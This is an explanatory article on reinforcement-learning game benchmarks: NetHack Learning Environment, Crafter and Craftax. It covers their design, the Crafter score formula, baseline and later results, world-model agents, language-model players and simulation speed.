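# Crafter, NetHack and other long-unsolved game benchmarks for reinforcement learning

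## Why reinforcement learning turned to roguelike and crafting games

Crafter and the NetHack Learning Environment (NLE) are game benchmarks for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) gave learning programs access to the full game of NetHack, a very hard dungeon game that dates from 1987. A year later, *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a small two-dimensional survival game in the style of Minecraft. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (Burchi and Timofte, 2025) reported a Crafter score of 58.1%, compared with 50.5% for human experts, but its program practised for ten times as many steps as Crafter's original rules allow. On 21 September 2026, a program running on the language model GPT-6 Astra won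 a game of NetHack, which Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, believes to be the first such win. As of December 2026, NetHack remains unsolved by NLE's own definition, which requires ten wins in a row with random characters in dungeons the program has never seen.

### Learning from reward

In a very simple game, a figure stands in a corridor of ten squares with a staircase in the last one. The program that controls the figure is called the agent. At each step, the agent receives an observation, here the number of the square the figure is on, and chooses an action, left or right. The game then returns a number called the reward, which is 1 if the figure has reached the staircase and 0 if not. An episode is one game from start to finish, and here it ends at the staircase or after 50 steps. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network that turns an observation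 into a probability for each possible action. Before training, the figure moves left and right at random and occasionally reaches the staircase by luck. When it does, the training algorithm makes the actions that led there more probable, and after enough episodes the figure walks straight to the staircase.

*Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formal objective, which is to find the policy that maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗRₜ. Here Rₜ is the reward at step t, counting from zero, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, which makes early rewards worth more than late ones. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 for reaching the staircase is worth 0.99⁸, or about 0.92, if the figure walks there directly and arrives on the ninth action, but only 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67, if it wanders and arrives on the 41st.

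The corridor's reward is sparse, meaning it is zero on almost every step. This does little harm in a corridor of ten squares. But if an untrained agent must make twenty particular left-or-right choices in a row before any reward arrives, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. Until it does, the algorithm has nothing to learn from.

Games suit reinforcement learning research because they are self-contained and progress in them is easy to measure. *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026), which is about training agents on a successor to Crafter, calls games "microcosms" that hold some of the difficulties a learning agent would meet in the real world. These difficulties vary by game, and the older benchmarks lacked some of them.

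### Atari and Montezuma's Revenge

For most of the 2010s the standard test was the Arcade Learning Environment, which appeared in 2013 and gives programs a common interface to several dozen Atari 2600 games. These games are nearly deterministic, so the same actions from the same start lead to almost the same screens. As Hafner points out, an agent can therefore approximately memorise a sequence of actions without learning to handle new situations. The corridor has the same flaw. If the staircase is always in square 10, the policy "go right nine times" earns the maximum score without using any observations, but it fails when the staircase's position changes from episode to episode.

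The rewards in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge are so sparse that methods which did well on the other Atari games could not learn it. This led to a long line of research into exploration. By 2020 the best method was Go-Explore, by Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues. Go-Explore keeps a record of the states it has visited and how it reached them. It picks one, returns to it by repeating the actions that led there, explores onward, and adds whatever it finds to the record. To judge whether two states count as the same place, it compares shrunken versions of their screen images.

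Returning to earlier states can greatly reduce the number of attempts an agent needs. If the agent facing twenty choices in a row could recognise when it had got five right and go back to that point at will, each stretch of five would take about 32 random attempts. The whole route would then take about 128 attempts instead of a million. But going back at will requires a world that is the same on every attempt. Küttler and colleagues called Go-Explore an impressive solution to Montezuma's Revenge, but said it overfits to that game because it exploits determinism to memorise routes to earlier states.

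### Worlds that change with every game

In procedural generation, an algorithm builds a new world for each episode instead of reusing a fixed map. A number called the seed determines the algorithm's random choices, so each seed gives a different world that can be recreated. Researchers can then train an agent on some seeds and test it on others.

Roguelikes, which people had played for decades, are turn-based dungeon games with generated levels and permanent death, modeled on the early game Rogue. NetHack descends from Rogue through a game called Hack. Exploration and careful use of scarce supplies matter more than quick reactions, and most players never master these games. Crafter is not a roguelike, but it also generates a new map for every episode.

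Küttler and colleagues ruled out Go-Explore for NetHack for two reasons. First, an agent almost never sees the same dungeon twice, so it cannot return to an earlier state. Second, nobody knew how to tell whether two NetHack states were alike. Each state is a grid filled from hundreds of possible symbols, and a change to one symbol may be trivial or fatal, so comparing shrunken versions of the picture would probably not work.

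The first reason applies to an agent that must play a world it has never seen, but not to search within a single known world. In November 2026, the software-testing company Antithesis reported in *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) that its system finds a winning path within five minutes on nearly 80% of NetHack seeds. Wilson describes running the software deterministically as the bare minimum for beating the game this way. However, a path for one seed is of no use on the next, and NLE's rules forbid saving and reloading a game during a test. The result supports the worry about Atari that a strong search method can win in a repeatable world without a policy that works anywhere else.

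Several researchers had proposed roguelikes as tests for learning programs before NLE. In 2019 Andrea Asperti and colleagues published an interface to Rogue and found that trained policies could learn rudimentary navigation. Yuji Kanagawa and Tomoyuki Kaneko built a similar environment with an adjustable level generator. Dustin Dannenhauer and colleagues argued for another roguelike, Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup, but supplied neither an environment nor experiments. The nearest predecessor to NLE was gym_nethack, by Jonathan Campbell and Clark Verbrugge, who seem to have been the first to propose NetHack as such a test. They removed boulders, traps and locked doors, along with the need to work out what unknown items do.

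Küttler and colleagues, who were presenting a rival environment, objected that these cuts left a game close to Rogue. The changes also tied gym_nethack to one version of NetHack, so recordings of people playing later versions would match it less and less. Their own environment kept NetHack's rules unchanged and added only what a program needs to read the game's state and control its seeds.

### Depth at a price researchers could pay

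Researchers also turned to these games because existing benchmarks required too much computing. The recommended Atari procedure calls for five training runs of 200 million steps on each of about 54 games. Hafner put this at more than 2,000 days of computing on a graphics processor (GPU), which most university laboratories could not afford. Richer games were also hard to use. Minecraft generates its worlds and has plenty to discover, but it ran slowly. StarCraft needed a lot of hardware and elaborate starting code that only specialists could extend.

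In May 2020, Küttler and colleagues measured how fast several environments ran on a laptop with an agent that acted at random. The last column below shows how long one copy of each game would take at that speed to run a billion steps, the number they used to train their first NetHack agents.

| Environment | Steps per second | Time for a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| NLE | 14,400 | 19 hours |
| Procgen (CoinRun) | 13,130 | 21 hours |
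| Atari (Montezuma's Revenge) | 900 | 13 days |
| Minecraft (MineRL) | 60 | more than six months |

Procgen, a set of 16 simple games with generated levels, ran almost as fast as the NetHack Learning Environment, but the argument against it was that it has too few kinds of things in it to keep researchers busy for long. NetHack has over 450 items and 580 types of monster, many of which affect one another. It still runs fast because it draws text symbols instead of pictures and simulates very little physics. According to Facebook AI's release announcement, *The NetHack Learning Environment to advance deep reinforcement learning* (2020), one high-end GPU could train an agent on hundreds of millions of steps a day. A single copy of the game on a laptop could produce 1.2 billion steps in the same time, so training was now slower than the game itself.

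Hafner shortened experiments in a different way, by putting many abilities into one game, Crafter, and limiting the agent to 1 million steps. Researchers train on one environment instead of 54 and get results within hours. This is due to the small amount of play allowed rather than fast code. A later rewrite called Craftax-Classic runs the same task 250 times faster, according to *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Hafner set the step limit low because a benchmark with a high limit would compare computing power rather than algorithms.

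Later work has exceeded such budgets. Burchi and Timofte used 10 million steps on Crafter, Cornelisse used 20 billion on its successor, and Matthews and colleagues ran their NetHack agents for 40 billion. Faster games reduced the computing time per step, so researchers ran more steps.

The two benchmarks also differ in what an agent must learn. Hafner objected that NetHack requires knowledge of many particular items, which takes an agent very many steps to acquire, and that its text symbols remove the need to learn visual perception. Crafter has simple rules and shows the agent only a small colour image. Both were hard at first. The best agent in Hafner's trials scored 10.0% on Crafter, and the best agents in the NLE trials reached about level 5 on average in NetHack's dungeon, which has more than 50 levels.

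### Open-ended, long-horizon and unsolved

Writers on these games use all three words as near-synonyms for "hard", but they mean different things.

An open-ended game has many goals and no fixed path through them. Crafter fits this definition fairly well, since players can approach its 22 goals along several routes, although the set of goals is finite. NetHack has one clearly defined goal and a great many ways to reach it, and experienced players invent further goals, such as winning without killing a single monster. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) uses "open-ended" more loosely, to describe a changing world in which agents meet situations that their training did not include.

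In a long-horizon task, consequences lie far from their causes. In Crafter, a sapling bears fruit many hundreds of steps after the agent plants it. In NetHack, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, an action in one area may have unexpected consequences far away, which makes it hard to work out which earlier actions caused a later success or failure. Researchers call this problem credit assignment. A long game can still have a short horizon if, for example, it consists of a thousand unrelated two-step puzzles. The length of a NetHack game also depends on whether it is measured in steps, which are single actions by the agent, or turns, which are units of the game's clock. Three key presses can make the hero rest for 99 turns.

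Discounting makes distant rewards hard to learn from. *PRO-LONG* (2026) puts a single NetHack game at over 10,000 actions. Matthews and colleagues trained with γ = 0.999, which reduces a reward 10,000 steps away to about 1/22,000 of its original value. A win at the end of the game then has almost no effect on the agent's first moves, so the agent needs nearer rewards to guide them.

Whether a game is unsolved depends on the agents available at the time, so that can change even if the game doesn't. Hafner wrote in 2021 that Minecraft was too complex for the methods of the time. In October 2026, *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) described four language-model agents that defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent, in 27 hours and 14 minutes, after 605 deaths. The agents wrote programs to control their characters, a very different method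 from the trial-and-error learning Hafner had in mind.

Whether a game counts as unsolved depends on the criterion as well as the date. In 2020, Facebook AI judged that solving NetHack was out of reach for the foreseeable future. In April 2026, Matthews and colleagues still called NLE unsolved, which was correct by the ten-wins rule. They added that, to their knowledge, only humans had ever beaten the game. This was wrong, because Ryan and colleagues count two wins by hand-written bots before 2020, both on an earlier version of the game. For Crafter, the usual criterion is the human experts' score of 50.5%. *CrafterDojo* (2025) reports a trained policy that outperformed its human expert on all 22 goals. Burchi and Timofte's 58.1% also exceeds the human experts' score, but it was measured at 10 million steps, and Hafner's limit was 1 million.

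## Crafter: the world, the 22 achievements and the score

### One episode

Crafter generates a new map of 64 by 64 cells at the start of every episode. A smooth random function lays out grassland, lakes and mountains, and the game then scatters objects such as trees in the forests and skeletons in the caves. Each map's seed depends on an initial seed and the episode number, so the initial seed is enough to recreate all the maps of a training run.

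The agent sees only 63 of the map's 4,096 cells at a time. Each observation is a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, showing an area nine cells wide and seven high with the player in the centre. Below this area, the image shows what the player is carrying and the player's levels of health, food, water and rest. The game also stores these values as numbers, but the rules forbid agents to use those numbers, so an agent has to learn to read the values from the image.

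At each step the agent picks one of 17 actions. It can do nothing, move in one of four directions, sleep, place one of four objects or make one of six tools. The remaining action, "do", applies to whatever is in front of the player, so it can chop a tree, drink from a lake or hit a zombie. An action has no effect if the player lacks the materials for it.

The player starts on grass with health, food, water and rest at their maximum of 9. Food, water and rest fall over time, and the player loses health once any of them reaches zero, so the player has to interrupt other work to hunt cows, find a lake and sleep. At night the image shows less and becomes noisy, and more zombies appear on the grass, so it is hard to survive without shelter. Caves offer shelter, but skeletons there shoot arrows. Lost health returns slowly while the player is fed and rested. The episode ends after 10,000 steps or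 when health reaches zero, which happens immediately if the player walks into lava.

### The achievements and the chain to a diamond

Crafter's 22 achievements are milestones the agent can reach in any episode. Seven are for collecting things (wood, stone, coal, iron, diamonds, saplings and water), four are for placing them (a table, a furnace, a stone and a plant), and six are for making a pickaxe and a sword from each of wood, stone and iron. The other five are eating a cow, eating a ripe plant, defeating a zombie, defeating a skeleton, and waking up after sleeping.

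Some achievements are independent, which tests whether an agent explores widely. Others form chains up to eight levels deep, according to *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, and the longest chain ends with collecting a diamond. The right-hand column below matches each step to the abilities Hafner wanted Crafter to test.

| Step | What the agent needs | Ability |
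|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | A tree in front of the player | Representation: finding objects in an image |
| Place a table | Wood | Credit assignment: gathering materials pays off only later |
| Make a wooden pickaxe | Wood, and a table nearby | Credit assignment |
| Collect stone | The wooden pickaxe | Generalisation: the same material turns up in different surroundings and at different times of day |
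| Make a stone pickaxe | Wood and stone, and a table nearby | Reusable skills: the agent has to gather wood again |
| Place a furnace | Stone | Deep exploration: the agent gets here only through the earlier steps |
| Collect coal and iron | The stone pickaxe, for the iron | Memory: iron is rare, so the agent should remember where it has already looked |
| Make an iron pickaxe | Wood, coal and iron, with a table and a furnace nearby | Reusable skills and credit assignment |
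| Collect a diamond | The iron pickaxe | Deep exploration and memory |

The matching is approximate. Hafner attached these abilities to features of the game as a whole, and declined to group the achievements under headings such as "memory" or "exploration" because any grouping would be subjective. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a suite of six games for testing language models, lists Crafter as a test of navigation, exploration, resource management and credit assignment, but not of long-term planning, although Hafner had counted long-term reasoning among the game's main challenges.

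The achievement with the longest wait, eating a ripe plant, is on a side branch. The agent must collect a sapling, place it, protect it from monsters for many hundreds of steps and then return to eat the fruit. Planting is so easy that a random agent does it in 44.6% of its episodes, but eating the fruit has turned out to be about as hard as finding a diamond.

### Reward, return and score

The agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode. It also loses 0.1 for every point of health lost and gains 0.1 for every point regained. The return is the sum of an episode's rewards, and its maximum is 22. Health starts at its maximum of 9, so the health rewards always add up to between −0.9 and 0, and rounding the return up gives the number of achievements. For example, an agent that unlocks 12 achievements and then starves has a return of 12 − 0.9 = 11.1. Many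 papers report the return as a percentage of 22.

Crafter's official measure is the score, a different number. For each achievement i, the researcher finds the success rate sᵢ, which is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocked it at least once. The score is then

S = exp((1/22) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ)) − 1,

where the sum runs over all 22 achievements. This is a geometric mean, with 1 added to each rate so that a single zero does not reduce the whole score to zero.

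The return depends on the average number of achievements an agent unlocks per episode, however they are spread, whereas the score favours an even spread. An agent that always unlocks the same 11 achievements and never the other 11 has about the same return as one that unlocks each of the 22 in half of its episodes, because both average 11 per episode. The first agent's score is √101 − 1, or about 9%, while the second's is 51 − 1, or 50%.

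The logarithm also gives rare successes more weight. Raising the success rate on one achievement from 0% to 1% doubles 1 + sᵢ, while raising it from 90% to 95% multiplies 1 + sᵢ by only 1.05. For an agent that scores 10%, the first change adds about 0.35 percentage points to the score and the second about 0.03. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026), which still uses Crafter at 1 million steps, points out that the first change adds more to the score than a rise from 90% to 100%. It adds as much as a rise from 49.5% to 100%.

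Hafner chose the geometric mean because finding a diamond once in a hundred episodes is much more progress than collecting wood slightly more often. It gives more weight to hard achievements without anyone having to decide in advance which ones are hard. But the training algorithm maximises reward rather than score, so an agent may earn a high reward by perfecting the easy achievements and ignoring the hard ones. Hafner acknowledged that agents can therefore rank differently by reward than by score.

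### The 2021 baselines and the human experts

Hafner's rules allow an agent 1 million steps. The success rates cover every episode in those steps, including the first ones, before the agent has learned anything, while the return covers only the last 100,000 steps. Hafner trained each of the following methods ten times with different seeds, and each run took less than a day on one GPU.

| Player | Score (%) | Return (out of 22) |
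|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 50.5 | 14.3 |
| DreamerV2 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| PPO | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Rainbow | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Plan2Explore, without the game's reward | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| RND, without the game's reward | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Random actions | 1.6 | 2.1 |

PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) adjusts the policy directly, in small steps, towards actions that led to more reward than expected. Rainbow estimates how much future reward each action will bring and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. DreamerV2 learns a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen next in the game, and trains its policy on predicted play. None of the three collected iron or a diamond. DreamerV2 made a stone pickaxe in 0.2% of its episodes.

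In these first results, score and return ranked the agents differently. Rainbow had a higher return than PPO but a lower score, because it was good at a few easy things, such as planting saplings, and almost never mined stone. RND had a higher score than random play but a much lower return. RND and Plan2Explore were tested on a second track, in which agents get no reward from the game and train only on an intrinsic reward for novelty. Such an agent may try something a few times and then move on, and this counts toward its score. In later work on this track, *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) reports that agents trained with its novelty reward unlock more achievements than those trained with RND or two other methods, although it used Craftax-Classic, the faster version of the game.

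The human figures come from five experts who read the instructions, practised for several hours and then recorded 100 episodes in total. They unlocked all 22 achievements in only five of those episodes. Their lowest success rates were 12% for collecting a diamond and 8% for eating a ripe plant.

The human and agent scores are not directly comparable, because Hafner measured people after practice but agents throughout training, which lowers the agents' scores. The human score of 50.5% is a useful reference point, but it is far below the limit of human ability. The experts planted a sapling in 24% of their episodes, about half the rate of random play, and made a wooden sword in 45%, although they collected wood and placed a table in every episode. They can hardly have found these tasks difficult. More likely, they did not aim for every achievement in every episode, and the geometric mean penalises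 that heavily.

### Progress at 1 million steps

DreamerV3, the 2023 successor to DreamerV2, raised the score to 14.5% and the return to 11.7, or 53.2% of the maximum. That same year, Curious Replay, which trains DreamerV3's world model more often on selected past experience, reached a score of 19.4%. Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) report in *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL* that Curious Replay improved on DreamerV3 at only a few achievements, which raised the score but not the return.

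Other researchers built world models from transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. These world models turn each image into a series of tokens and predict the next image token by token. The early ones did not do especially well on Crafter. *Learning to Play Atari in a World of Tokens* (2024) reports a return of 12.2 for a method called DART and 11.7 for DreamerV3, a gap well within the variation between runs. It also reports 9.23 for the older IRIS method, whereas Dedieu and colleagues list IRIS at 25% of the maximum, or 5.5. Since two reports of the same method can differ this much, small gaps between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

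Since 2025, the leading results have come from Craftax-Classic. It has the same rules as Crafter but generates its maps with a slightly different random function, according to *Craftax* (2024). Dedieu and colleagues warn that results on the two versions may not match exactly.

Dedieu and colleagues first improved a PPO agent by giving it a larger network and a memory. This agent trained in 15 minutes and beat DreamerV3 on both measures without any world model. They then added a transformer world model and made three changes to the usual recipe:

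- They trained the policy on real play as well as predicted play, and began using predicted play only after 200,000 steps, when the predictions had become reliable. Starting at once cut the return from 67.4% to 33.5%.
- They cut each image into 81 square patches and kept a growing list of the patches seen so far. Each token then always stands for the same patch, which makes the next image easier to predict.
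- They had the model predict all the tokens of the next image together instead of one after another.

The resulting agent had a return of 67.4% and was the first at this budget to exceed the human experts' return of 65.0%. Its score was 27.9%, slightly more than half the experts' score.

Some of that gain depends on knowledge of the game. Crafter draws its world from square tiles, and each patch covered exactly one tile. With larger patches that straddled the tiles, the return fell to 45.6%, below that of the agent without a world model. The human average varies by about 10 points either way, so a lead of 2.4 points is small.

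*Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2026) started from the same agent, whose predicted worlds contained errors such as a cow that splits into two or vanishes. Its method lets the world model copy tokens from the previous image, each at most once, instead of generating every one. The resulting agent reached a return of 72.5% and a score of 35.6%. Most of the improvement came from a separate change, a better encoding of where and when each token occurs in the transformer's input, which alone raised the score from 27.2% to 33.9%, and copying added the other 1.7 points.

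| Player (1 million steps for agents) | Version | Score (%) | Return (% of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Crafter | 50.5 | 65.0 |
| DreamerV2 (2021) | Crafter | 10.0 | 41 |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | Crafter | 14.5 | 53.2 |
| Curious Replay (2023) | Crafter | 19.4 | not given |
| DART (2024) | Crafter | not given | 55.5 |
| Dedieu and colleagues, no world model | Craftax-Classic | 16.8 | 55.5 |
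| Dedieu and colleagues, world model | Craftax-Classic | 27.9 | 67.4 |
| Kim and colleagues | Craftax-Classic | 35.6 | 72.5 |

An agent can have a higher return than people and still have a lower score, for two reasons. The score includes the agent's early episodes, before it has learned much, while the return covers only the end of training. The score also drops sharply when some achievements are never unlocked. An agent that always unlocked the same 16 achievements and never the other six would have a return of about 73% but a score of only 28%. The human experts unlocked fewer achievements per episode, but between them they unlocked all 22 often enough for each to raise the score.

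### Longer training

Hafner also trained DreamerV2 for 50 million steps to study its behaviour, not to produce a benchmark result. The agent dug tunnels, built bridges across lakes, walled itself into caves at night and occasionally made iron tools. Others have since reported scores from longer runs.

At 10 million steps, large versions of older methods already had higher returns than the human experts' 14.3. Burchi and Timofte list DreamerV3 at 15.4 and Δ-IRIS, a successor to IRIS, at 16.1. Both still scored below the humans, at 39.6% and 42.5%. Burchi and Timofte's own agent, EMERALD, had a return of 16.8 and was the first to beat the human score too, at 58.1%. Its world model keeps track of where things are in the image, so it preserves small details, such as diamonds and arrows, that DreamerV3's tends to lose.

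These runs differ from Hafner's procedure both in length and in how success rates were calculated. Burchi and Timofte used 256 test episodes after training, so early failures did not count. This makes the comparison with practised humans fairer, but it means that their 58.1% is not directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' 35.6%. EMERALD also passed the human score without matching people at the two hardest achievements. It found a diamond in 0.5% of episodes and ate a ripe plant in 0.1%. It made up for this by doing better at other achievements, such as making an iron pickaxe, which it did in 41.5% of episodes, compared with 26% for the human experts.

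*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, October 2026) reports a PPO agent that trained on Craftax-Classic for 100 billion steps, 100,000 times Hafner's limit. The agent received the contents of each cell as symbols, so it did not have to learn to interpret images. The table gives its success rates on the last achievements in the sequence that ends with collecting a diamond, and on eating a ripe plant.

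| Achievement (% of episodes) | Human experts | DreamerV2, 1 million steps | Burchi and Timofte, 10 million | Naderi and colleagues, 10 billion | Naderi and colleagues, 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect iron | 53.0 | 0.0 | 71.2 | 98.3 | 100 |
| Make an iron pickaxe | 26.0 | 0.0 | 41.5 | 96.6 | 94.4 |
| Collect a diamond | 12.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 30.5 | 41.7 |
| Eat a ripe plant | 8.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 20.3 | 52.8 |

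After 100 billion steps, the agent's rate on every other achievement was above 90%. Its 22 rates give a score of about 92% under Hafner's formula. These figures are rough because they come from a single training run and probably only a few dozen episodes. In a larger test, an earlier version of the agent, trained for 10 billion steps, found a diamond in 35.0% of 10,000 episodes.

In that test, 69% of the episodes ended in lava, and the reward rule seems to be responsible. Once the agent has unlocked nearly everything, almost all the remaining reward comes from changes in health. Losing a health point reduces the reward by 0.1 immediately, and regaining it later adds slightly less than 0.1 after discounting, so staying alive has a small negative value. Starving reduces the reward as health drains away, but in this setup walking into lava ends the episode without a penalty. In 99.2% of these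 deaths, food, water or energy had already fallen to 2 or less. When Naderi and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty of 2 points for dying, this behaviour stopped and the success rates for diamonds and ripe plants rose significantly, so part of the game's apparent difficulty came from a flaw in its reward rule.

### Language models

A language model can play Crafter without being trained on the game, because its training text describes similar games. Paglieri and colleagues gave several models a text description of the player's surroundings, such as "tree 3 steps to your north-west", along with the list of achievements and the materials that each tool requires. The models therefore did not have to interpret the image or discover the rules, which are two of the tasks that Hafner set.

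According to Epoch AI's *BALROG* page, the benchmark's Crafter result is the percentage of the 22 achievements that a model reaches, averaged over episodes. This makes it comparable with the return but not with Hafner's score. Over ten episodes, GPT-4o did best with text alone, at 33.1%, or about seven achievements, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 32.7%. When the models also received an image, Gemini 1.5 Pro led with 37.3%, but one of the larger Llama models did much worse than with text alone. Paglieri and colleagues suspected that Crafter's flat tiles were unfamiliar to the models, but redrawing the scenes with three-dimensional Minecraft graphics did not help.

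These are 2024 models, and much stronger ones have replaced them. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, a newer but small model, by having it play 200 practice episodes of up to 2,000 actions each. After every ten episodes, a second copy of the model studied the recordings and wrote or corrected short programs for the player to use, such as one that walks to a given resource. On 30 test episodes, this approach did better than four alternatives, including one with no learning, but every method unlocked fewer than 30% of the achievements.

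The limit of 2,000 actions is probably not the main reason. In one example episode, Naderi and colleagues' agent had unlocked almost everything except the diamond by step 300. Huang and colleagues also stopped episodes after 30 minutes, which may have prevented some achievements. On a simpler game in the same study, the written programs raised success from about 67% to nearly 100%. Crafter's worlds vary more, so a fixed routine is less likely to work in the next one.

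Neither study provides much evidence about the best models of late 2026, because a low Crafter result for GPT-4o or GPT-5.4-mini reflects those particular models and the software around them. One of those newer models has won NetHack, a far longer and more complicated game, and a team of others has finished Minecraft.

### In what sense Crafter is still unsolved

Hafner's rules do not set a score at which Crafter counts as solved, so whether it has been solved depends on the standard. Agents reached the human experts' average return within 1 million steps in 2025, at least on Craftax-Classic. An agent has also reached the experts' score, but with 10 million steps. The best score within the original limit of 1 million steps is 35.6%, from May 2026, which is still below the experts' score. The strictest standard is unlocking all 22 achievements in nearly every episode. The human experts did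 not do this, and no agent described here does, even after 100 billion steps.

Most researchers now use Crafter to try out ideas rather than to push the frontier. *CrafterDojo* compares it to MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that computer-vision researchers use to check that a new method works before moving on to harder data. Ordinary PPO can learn nearly everything in the game in longer runs, so the open question at 1 million steps is how quickly an agent can learn from scratch.

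## Craftax: a faster and deeper successor to Crafter

Crafter's limit of 1 million steps kept experiments short, and its Python code ran too slowly for researchers who wanted to lift the limit and study much longer learning. On their project's home page, *The Craftax Benchmark*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues complain that existing benchmarks for open-ended learning are either too slow or too simple. They released two games in 2024, the first of which was Craftax-Classic, a fast copy of Crafter. A PPO agent trained on it for a billion steps, which took 51 minutes on one GPU, earned about 90% of the maximum return and reliably unlocked every achievement except those involving diamonds and ripe plants. Because Crafter was close to solved with that much training, the designers also built the full Craftax, which adds eight underground floors to Crafter's world.

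### Running the game on the graphics processor

In most reinforcement learning experiments, the game runs on the CPU and the policy network runs on the GPU, so at every step the observation has to be sent to the GPU and the chosen action sent back. Craftax is written in JAX, a library that compiles Python code to run on a GPU. The game, the network and the training algorithm all run there, which removes these transfers and lets thousands of games run in parallel.

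*Craftax* reports the speeds below, all measured on one desktop computer with a high-end gaming GPU. They cover the whole training process, which is why NetHack appears slower here than in Küttler and colleagues' test with a random agent. The exception is MineRL, whose speed was measured with an agent acting at random.

| Environment | Steps per second | Time for a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Craftax-Classic | 405,618 | 41 minutes |
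| Craftax | 266,961 | 62 minutes |
| Procgen | 7,638 | 36 hours |
| NetHack | 5,628 | 2 days |
| Crafter | 1,580 | 7 days |
| Minecraft (MineRL) | 133 | 87 days |

Craftax-Classic ran 257 times as fast as Crafter in this comparison, but it supplied the contents of each cell as symbols, while Crafter had to draw an image. Craftax runs about ten times faster with symbols than with images, so with images the speed-up would probably be nearer 25 times. The designers consider images unnecessary because exploration and memory do not depend on them. Their official tests use only symbols, so they omit the visual learning that Hafner wanted Crafter to require.

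JAX also restricts how a game can work. It requires every list to have a fixed size, so Craftax-Classic allows at most three zombies at a time. When many games run in parallel, JAX cannot perform an operation for only some of them. A simple implementation would therefore generate a new nine-floor world for every game at every step and discard more than 99% of them. Craftax instead generates one new world for every 16 games and gives these to whichever games have just ended, which roughly doubles the speed.

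Programmers have since rewritten Craftax in lower-level languages. In *craftax.cu autocuda results*, brycelelbach lists 107,000 training steps per second for the JAX version and 796,000 for a version in CUDA (Nvidia's GPU programming language) on the same model of graphics card. An optimised CUDA version on a newer card reached 3 million.

### Eight floors below Crafter

Craftax has nine floors, numbered 0 to 8, and generates them anew for each episode. Floor 0 is essentially Crafter's world. Ladders lead down from it to a dungeon, the gnomish mines, sewers, vaults, troll mines, a fire realm, an ice realm and finally a graveyard. Some floors are dark, so the player has to place torches to see.

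Most additions are in the style of NetHack. There are 19 kinds of creature instead of three, and damage can be physical, fire or ice. The player can make armour, shoot a bow found in a chest on level 1, and learn fire and ice spells from books. Enchantments use up gemstones and mana (magical energy), and either add fire or ice damage to a weapon or protect against it. The designers wanted no single strategy to work on every floor. For example, monsters in the fire realm block 90% of physical damage and all fire damage, so a player relying on a plain sword and fireballs needs an ice spell or an ice enchantment there.

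Potions come in six colours, and the game shuffles their effects at the start of every episode, so the agent has to try them and remember the results. The agent earns a point for each new floor and can spend it on strength, dexterity or intelligence. Strength adds health and melee damage, dexterity helps with the bow and lets the agent go longer without food, drink or sleep, and intelligence improves magic. An early choice can help or hurt many floors later. In the graveyard, the agent has to survive waves of every earlier type of enemy to defeat the final boss, a necromancer.

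The agent has 43 actions instead of the 17 in Crafter, and an episode can last 100,000 steps instead of 10,000. One of the designers, who knew the rules well, needed about five hours to unlock every achievement in one game, with unlimited time to think before each action. This shows that a person can finish Craftax, but unlike the human result for Crafter, it is not an average over several players.

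### Rewards and step budgets

*Craftax* mentions 65 achievements in its text but lists 67, and the rewards add up to the stated maximum return of 226 only when all 67 are counted. Apart from the weights below, the reward rules are the same as in Crafter.

| Difficulty | Reward each | Achievements | Total | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 | 25 | 25 | All 22 from Crafter; making a torch |
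| Intermediate | 3 | 18 | 54 | Entering the dungeon; finding a bow |
| Advanced | 5 | 15 | 75 | Entering the sewers; casting a fireball |
| Very advanced | 8 | 9 | 72 | Entering the fire realm; defeating the necromancer |

The designers first tried a reward of 1 for every achievement. Agents that went down to the dungeon usually died quickly, so they learned to stay out of it. Larger rewards for harder achievements made the risk worthwhile, but the designers had to decide in advance which achievements were hard, a judgement that Hafner's geometric mean avoids. The weighting also makes percentages from the two games incomparable, since unlocking all 22 Crafter achievements earns 100% of the maximum in Crafter but less than 10% in Craftax.

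Craftax has two official challenges with different step limits. The 1-billion-step challenge is for research on exploration and long-term planning. A run takes about an hour on one GPU, while a person playing at five steps per second would need more than six years. The 1-million-step challenge measures how much an agent learns from little practice, and a run can take only seconds.

### The 2024 baselines

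When Craftax was released, plain PPO and PPO with memory mastered most of the basic achievements within a billion steps. The agent with memory entered the dungeon more often and did best overall, but no agent made progress on the advanced or very advanced achievements. Agents almost never reached the gnomish mines on level 2.

The designers also tested three exploration bonuses, which are extra rewards for novelty. RND and ICM reward situations that are new over the whole of training, while E3B rewards situations unlike earlier ones in the same episode. None of them improved the return, and E3B significantly reduced it. The designers suggest that Craftax's rewards are frequent enough to learn from directly, so a bonus may only distract the agent. E3B was the best method at eating a ripe plant, which the PPO agent with memory ignored. Discounting may also explain why that agent ignored the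 plant, because with the γ of 0.99 that the PPO agents used, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value.

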